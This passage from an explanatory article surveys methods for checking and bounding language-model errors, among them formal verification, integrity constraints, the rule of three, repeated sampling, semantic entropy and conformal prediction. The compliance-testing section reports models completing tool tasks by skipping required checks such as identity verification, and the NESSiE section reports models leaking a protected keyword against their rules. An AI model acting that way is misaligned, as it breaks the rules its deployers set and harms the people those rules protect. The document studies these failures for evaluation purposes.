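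*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might translate this sentence into a formula that requires a certificate from both sides, one that also requires a signed token, or one that accepts any valid credential. A company enforcing the rule needs a formula at least as strict as the sentence, while a customer relying on the rule needs one that assumes no more than the sentence promises.

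For enforcement, their method starts with strict formulas that a language model judges sufficient, and loosens them one step at a time. At each step, a solver finds the cases that the looser formula would newly admit, and the language model judges whether those cases still satisfy the sentence. In the leave example, changing "and" to "or" would admit workers who meet only one condition, so the model would have to judge whether a worker with 14 months and 1,200 hours qualifies under the written policy, which is easier than judging a whole formula.

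This method never chose an unsafe formula in 20 AWS security cases that experts assessed, while taking the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in five of them. The researchers confirmed three unsafe choices among another 152 statements, but there may have been more, because they inspected by hand only the choices that a language model had flagged.

Tests of translation accuracy also have flaws. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports removing 48.43 percent of the data from existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. A system tested on such data could lose points for a correct translation or gain them for a wrong one. *NeuroSTAR* also covers driving law, where the main obstacle was that the formal language had no terms for some things the law mentions.

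### Constraints on text in a database

Databases have long used integrity constraints, such as a requirement that every order belong to an existing customer. Lee and colleagues at Brown University propose semantic integrity constraints, which apply this idea to text that a language model produces during a database query. In their example, a hospital uses a model to extract examination and laboratory results from patients' records, summarise each medical history and pick out patients likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The user states the conditions the output must meet, and the database determines how to check them.

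| Constraint | Example | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The summary has fewer than 1,000 characters | A fixed program |
| Exclusion | The summary contains no test results | A language model |
| Grounding of extracts | The laboratory results appear word for word in the record | A fixed program |
| Grounding of summaries | The summary agrees with the record | A language or fact-checking model |
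| Soundness | The reasoning behind a suspected case of sepsis is valid | A language model |
| Relevance | The extracted history is medical, not social | A language model |

Lee and colleagues treat the fixed programs as completely reliable, but the programs are reliable only for checking the condition as written. For example, a word-for-word check would accept "chest pain" as an extract from a record that reads "no chest pain".

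The user also decides what happens when output fails a check. The database can try again, drop the record, cancel the query or continue with the faulty text. In the hospital example, if a summary still contains test results after one retry, the database flags it and passes it to the next step, so someone has to look at the flag to catch the error.

The paper presents a design and does not measure how many errors it would catch. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, tested a system with a similar division of work, which helps experts write damage reports on medical devices. It detected over 83 percent of hallucinations in dates, identifiers and numbers, which it compares exactly, and 72 percent of fabrications in free text, which it compares by similarity of meaning.

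### Completing a task by breaking a rule

Formal rules can also cover what a model does with software tools. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, built a test of 240 tasks in banking, remote healthcare and smart homes. Each model received a regulation, a list of tools and a request, and had to write a program to carry out the request. The requests left out the safety steps. For example, a user might ask for a new account with system access without mentioning the identity check that the regulation requires first.

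The researchers expressed the regulations in temporal logic, which describes the order of events, using two patterns:

- ¬((¬check) U action): the action must not happen before the check;
- □(trigger → ◇response): whenever the trigger occurs, the response must follow at some point.

A program passed only if it achieved the requested result and broke no rule. Song and colleagues call a result achieved by breaking a rule an "unsafe success". A test that checked only the result would count the new account as a success even if the program had skipped the identity check.

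GPT-5 passed 75 percent of the time when the request listed the steps of a smart-home task, but only 28 percent when it gave just the goal. Some of the failing programs did not complete the task, rather than completing it unsafely. But the researchers report that models shifted towards unsafe behaviour when they had to plan the steps themselves, even though they had been given the regulation. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models in the test are now out of date.

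This test also depended on translation. A language model drafted the formal rules, and the authors kept only those they all agreed on. They rejected about a quarter, even though they had restricted the model to two patterns. The patterns also ignore amounts, so a program that checked a customer's identity and then transferred ten times the requested sum would break none of these ordering rules.

### Why proofs in Lean are different

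Mathematicians also use language models with formal checkers, with much stronger results. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) attributes one system's score of 95.08 percent on a set of mathematical problems to this check. The paper contrasts the check with language models acting as judges, which sometimes accept wrong answers.

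A proof in Lean begins with a theorem already stated in formal language. Someone must check that this statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind, but they can do so without reading the proof, which may be thousands of lines long. An and colleagues point out that work on mathematics also usually starts from a theory that people have already formalised. A company's leave policy has no such foundation, so someone must translate its rules, its variables and the facts of each conversation into formal logic.

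Lean would not have caught the "or" in the leave rule. The worker's eligibility follows from "eligible = (months ≥ 12 or hours ≥ 1,250)" and "months = 14", so Lean would accept the proof. The same limit appears in *Safe Autoformalization*, where Acar and Goldweber used Lean to check their theorems, including the theorem that their method chooses a safe formula if the language model never wrongly accepts a step. The theorem is correct, but the model sometimes did wrongly accept a step, so unsafe formulas could still get through.

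### Terms such as "reasonable"

Some rules cannot be translated exactly into formal logic. Lawyers in federal court must make a "reasonable inquiry" before signing a filing, and Air Canada had to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. Lawmakers and courts use such words because they cannot list every situation in advance. Amazon itself says automated reasoning does not suit subjective decisions that need human judgment, in a post that HKU SPACE republished as *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025). *interwhen* (2026), which describes a system that translates company policies into Lean, gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check reliably.

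Suppose the leave policy also requires "reasonable notice". One option is to add a true-or-false variable called reasonableNotice. The solver can work out what follows from its value, but a person or a language model must do the difficult part of deciding that value. Another option is to replace the phrase with a number, such as 14 days. The solver can check this exactly, but the company has then changed its policy. If a worker's baby arrives early, a court could find two days' notice reasonable, but the solver would reject it.

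The company could instead formalise only the clear cases, much as Acar and Goldweber place a sentence between a stricter and a looser formula. It might decide that 30 days' notice is always enough and that giving none is never enough when the worker could have given some. The solver could settle those cases and send the rest to a personnel manager. The company would have to choose both limits itself, and if it treated too many cases as clear, the solver would approve or refuse leave in cases that needed a person's judgment.

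## Estimating how often a model fails before release

A company that can't translate all its rules into logic can still try its system on sample questions before release and count the errors. Suppose an airline asks a new chatbot 1,000 questions about refunds, checks every answer and finds no mistakes. The chatbot may still make mistakes, but the result puts a likely upper limit on its error rate.

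If the chatbot fails on a share p of questions, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. A model with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that.

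| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who reported operations without complications, but only for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct might still do so in as many as 3 percent of future operations.

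A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the airline's team finds one error in its 1,000 questions and repairs it, the team needs new questions for the next test. A clean result on the same 1,000 wouldn't bring the limit back to 0.3 percent, because the team has adjusted the chatbot to those questions.

Checking the answers usually costs more than generating them. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million answers takes three million answers with no failures, and at a minute each a person would need 50,000 hours, or 25 working years, to check them. Software is faster but misses some errors. If a checker catches a fraction r of errors (its recall) and finds none in n answers, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(r × n). The omission checker that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes had a recall of 36.9 percent, so if it found no omissions in 1,000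 notes, the omission rate could still be as high as about 0.8 percent.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aerospace engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testers would wait more than 1.1 million years on average to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

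Repairing bugs during the test doesn't shorten the test enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each successive bug causes failures less often than the one before.

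Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. If a program has run without failure for a time t₀, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. Claiming higher reliability requires other evidence, such as a record of success with the same development method. That evidence is also weaker than it looks, because by a related formula, a developer whose last eight products all met their target has only a 90 percent chance of meeting it with the ninth.

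Most uses of language models don't require a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and tests can run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could validate even a one-in-a-billion system in about 16 months if it received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second. But they added that someone must also decide whether each output is correct. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and whatever judges the results. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developer can feasibly collect.

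### When users ask different questions

All these calculations assume that the test questions resemble the questions people will ask. Suppose a chatbot gets 0.1 percent of routine questions wrong and 4 percent of unusual ones. If 5 percent of the test questions are unusual, the expected failure rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.3%

If 30 percent of customers' questions are unusual, the error rate in use is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 1.3 percent, more than four times the rate in the test. The chatbot is the same, and only the mix of questions differs. A larger test with the original mix would have been more precise, but the estimate would still have been too low. A test also can't measure errors on subjects it leaves out. Aesthetify could have asked its chatbot thousands of questions about prices and opening hours without learning that it invented specialist titles.

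A model may also have seen a public benchmark's questions or answers in training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists this contamination among the reasons researchers now question whether benchmark scores measure ability. Even a perfect score on questions the model has seen does not set an upper limit on how often it will fail on new ones.

The estimate also depends on the failure rate staying constant, but developers replace models and deployers rewrite instructions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, and saw no way to rule this out other than running the repaired program for a long time. An airline that changes the model behind its chatbot should therefore not carry over the limit on the failure rate that it established for the old model.

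### Asking the same question many times

A model's answer to the same question can change between attempts, so a test can also repeat its questions. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) calls its method Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, after the engineering practice of stressing products to expose weaknesses.

Broadwater chose about 225 prompts, five from each risk category, from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of how models handle risky requests. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered each prompt three times, then up to 100 times at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable token. A reply counted as a failure if, for instance, it was harmful, incoherent or should have been a refusal. The experiment therefore measured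 unsafe replies rather than factual errors, though a hospital could check for factual errors by repeating questions about doses in the same way.

With three replies per prompt, an average of 14.4 percent of replies failed. Three models failed 7 to 11 percent of the time and the fourth about 32 percent. All three replies were acceptable for 81.7 percent of model-prompt pairs. More repetitions exposed failures on prompts that had looked safe, including some that a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar benchmark scores, and most estimates became stable only after 20 to 50 replies. In a preliminary test of one small model, the failure rate rose from 5.5 percent at temperature zero to 7.6 percent at temperature one.

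Broadwater concludes that tests with few repetitions systematically underestimate the risk. Such tests are indeed more likely to miss that a particular prompt is unsafe. If a model fails on a prompt 5 percent of the time, the chance that all replies will be acceptable is 0.95³, or 86 percent, with three replies and 8 percent with 50. But the expected failure rate doesn't depend on the number of repetitions. If 200 prompts each fail 5 percent of the time, three replies to each will produce about 30 failures in 600, which is still 5 percent.

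Repeating the questions also shows how the failures are distributed. Suppose two chatbots are both wrong 5 percent of the time. One always gets the same five questions in 100 wrong, and the other gets every question wrong one time in 20. The company can find the first chatbot's errors by asking each question once, and can then correct those five answers. The second chatbot can get any question wrong, but asking again after a wrong answer will usually produce a different one, which exposes the error.

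The test also needs many different questions. Ten questions asked 100 times each still make 1,000 trials, but seeing no failures wouldn't support an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate for other questions. Even if the chatbot always failed on 26 percent of all possible questions, there would be a 5 percent chance that ten questions picked at random included none of those.

### Errors that should never happen

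Another approach is to test rules so simple that any failure is a reason not to release the system. *NESSiE* (Bertram and Geiping, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind. In each case, the model receives a rule, for example that it may reveal a keyword only to a user who gives the right password. The model passes only if it reveals the keyword to a user who meets the condition and withholds it from one who does not, so it can't pass by always answering or always refusing. The benchmark has 41 cases with 93 combinations of rule and request. The researchers ran each combination nine times (837 prompts per model) and used a program to search the replies for the keyword.

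| Model | Passed both parts | Revealed the keyword when it should | Withheld it when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.6% | 96.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | 62.4% | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.7% | 87.5% | 22.8% |

None of the 16 models, all since superseded, passed every case. Fifteen of them were better at revealing the keyword than at withholding it. Some replies stated the rule correctly and then broke it, printing the password in the same sentence that refused to give it. When a case required an extra step before applying the rule, such as recognising an anagram, the average score was only 63.4 percent.

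Bertram and Geiping also inserted about 2,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the rule and the request. The models they tested this way scored at least 15 percent lower. They still revealed the keyword when they should, so the drop came from revealing it when they should not. Customers often chat about other things before making a request that the rule covers, and a test that always starts with that request would miss this weakness.

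A clinic could also ask paired questions, one about a specialist and one about a doctor who isn't a specialist, to detect filters as crude as Aesthetify's.

A perfect score on the benchmark would prove little about how a model handles other rules. Running the same 41 cases nine times gives 369 results but only 41 different cases, and a model that passes all 41 could still fail about 7 percent of new cases of the same kind. Bertram and Geiping therefore describe passing their benchmark as necessary for release but not sufficient.

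### Detecting errors from disagreement

Once the system is in use, nobody has an answer key, but the system can run the same question several times and compare the answers. Comparing their meaning works better than comparing their wording, because "5 milligrams" and "five mg" look different but mean the same. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach.

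Their method draws ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version of the formula that needs only the number of answers in each group. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose seven answers give a dose of 5 milligrams, two give 50 and one gives 10. The entropy is

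−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when ten answers all have the same meaning and reaches its maximum of 2.30 when all ten have different meanings. An assistant might decline to answer when the entropy exceeds a threshold the deployer sets.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They measured how often a wrong answer got a higher entropy than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. The average over 30 combinations of model and task was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording. The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, the method treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

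One method for checking longer texts splits each passage into separate claims, generates questions that each claim would answer, and puts those questions back to the model. A test of this method used 150 claims from short biographies written by GPT-4. A hospital could apply it to a clinical note, but like any method that checks one claim at a time, it would miss information the note leaves out.

The method detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, errors that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. As they acknowledge, it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers wrongly give a dose of 50 milligrams, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten had correctly given 5 milligrams. The method can also miss errors that the model repeats nearly every time, since a wrong answer with a probability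 of 95 percent will appear in all ten samples about 60 percent of the time.

Later work suggests that errors repeated across samples are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12 percent of one small Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers were wrong on questions where every sample had the same meaning. A deployer who treated agreement between samples as proof of correctness would have sent all of these wrong answers to users.

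*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which two small models gave a probability of at least 95 percent. Agreement between samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with scores of 0.535 and 0.516, partly because the study selected very probable answers, which rarely vary. A measure of how the models spread their remaining probability over other tokens did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but when comparing a right answer with a wrong one, it still ranked the right answer as more suspect over a quarter of the time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* describes another remedy, which is to train a model to vary its answers more when it is unsure, so that disagreement reveals more of its errors.

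### Abstaining beyond an error budget

A deployer can't tell from an entropy threshold how many errors will get through. Other methods start with an acceptable error rate, such as 5 percent, and work out which answers the system should withhold. A stricter setting also withholds more correct answers, as in Demir's experiment on legal holdings.

Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to set the threshold. Suppose a company has 999 such questions and calculates a score for each that is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. It sorts the scores from low to high and uses the 950th as the threshold. For a new question, the system keeps every candidate answer that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined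 ranking. It therefore falls in the first 950 places, and the system keeps the right answer, at least 95 percent of the time.

The system can then answer when one candidate remains and abstain otherwise. But the 95 percent guarantee covers all questions, including those on which the system abstains. Out of 1,000 questions, 50 may have no right answer among their remaining candidates. If only 400 questions end with a single candidate, all 50 could be among them, and 12.5 percent of the answers that users see would be wrong. Some versions avoid this by calibrating the rule for accepting answers, but none ensures that the system will answer often. If the model's probabilities hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, most questions will keep several candidates, so the system will abstain on them.

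Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, points out that conformal guarantees are also averages over different questions. A system could be right 98 percent of the time on the common 90 percent of questions and only 68 percent of the time on the rest, and still average 95 percent. Mohandas's own method sets a budget for each question separately. The system generates answers to the question one at a time, and an automatic verifier marks each as valid or invalid. After n answers, the system adds a safety margin to the share that were invalid:

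margin = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/0.05) / (2n) )

If the share of failed answers plus the margin is within the budget, the system generates one more answer and sends it to the user. If the share minus the margin exceeds the budget, the system abstains. Otherwise it keeps generating answers, and abstains if it reaches a maximum number without a result. If the samples are independent and the verifier is right, a question that passes has a true failure rate within the budget, with 95 percent confidence.

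In the experiment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered easy, medium and hard questions. The system withheld none of the answers to easy questions, half of those to medium ones and all of those to hard ones, which included questions about future events. Every answer it sent passed the verifier. However, the error budget was 40 percent, which no hospital would accept for doses, and smaller budgets soon require many more valid answers. The table shows how many consecutive valid answers Mohandas's formula requires, compared with a test whose length the company fixes in advance.

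| Error budget | Valid answers needed, Mohandas's formula | Valid answers needed, fixed number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 | 6 |
| 10% | 296 | 29 |
| 5% | 1,222 | 59 |
| 1% | about 32,300 | 299 |

The formula needs more answers partly because it lets the system stop at any time, and partly because its margin doesn't account for rare failures varying less. The reported results also don't fit the formula. Easy questions reportedly passed after 9.3 answers on average, but under the formula none could have passed before the 17th. Hard questions reportedly failed after 6.1 on average, but a question needs at least seven answers to fail, even if all of them are invalid.

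The larger difficulty is that the guarantee doesn't cover errors the verifier accepts, such as a wrong dose. A verifier that could reliably identify the right dose could check each answer before the user saw it, and the system would not need to estimate a failure rate first. The method does have an advantage over semantic entropy, since a reliable verifier would also reject an error that the model repeats every time.

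### Answering only when several versions agree

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use neither the verifier nor the budget. They train five versions of a model on the same kind of data with different settings, and each version assigns a probability to every candidate answer. The system commits to an answer only if the lowest of that answer's five probabilities is above every other answer's highest probability. Otherwise it presents all the answers it can't rule out.

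For example, a user might ask for the deadline to appeal against a federal agency. If the five versions give "60 days" probabilities between 0.55 and 0.75, and "30 days" between 0.20 and 0.40, the system answers "60 days". If one version instead gives "30 days" a probability of 0.60, the ranges overlap and the system presents both answers. Averaging the versions could hide that disagreement. For open-ended questions, the system groups answers by meaning and treats any probability it has not explored as if it might belong to a competing answer, which makes it more cautious.

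On multiple-choice questions, three small models committed to a single answer 73 to 91 percent of the time and were right in 89 to 98 percent of those cases. On two sets of open questions, they committed only a quarter to a half of the time and were right in more than 90 percent of those cases. When the researchers replaced the passage that should have contained the answer with a wrong one, the commitment rate on one set fell from 31–48 percent to 4–8 percent. This drop is useful for a chatbot with retrieval, which may receive the wrong document.

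The ranges also separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy did. On three sets of open questions, one model scored 0.83 to 0.85 with the ranges and 0.71 to 0.81 with semantic entropy. The ranges require five times the computing of a single model.

A deployer can also specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. The system then answers only if the lower bound on its estimated probability of being correct reaches the threshold set by that penalty, such as 0.9 for a penalty of 9 points.

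Unlike conformal prediction, this method does not guarantee an error rate. Manchingal and colleagues compared the ranges with the observed accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the ranges matched in 24 of 30 groups of answers. Most of the mismatches were among the most confident answers. Adding versions can only widen the ranges and make the system commit less often, but all five versions start from the same pretrained model and can share its errors. If that model learned the 30-day rule without the exception for federal agencies, all five may confidently give the wrong deadline, and the system will commit to it. The company would discover this only by asking the system about an appeal against a federal agency and comparing the answer with the rule.
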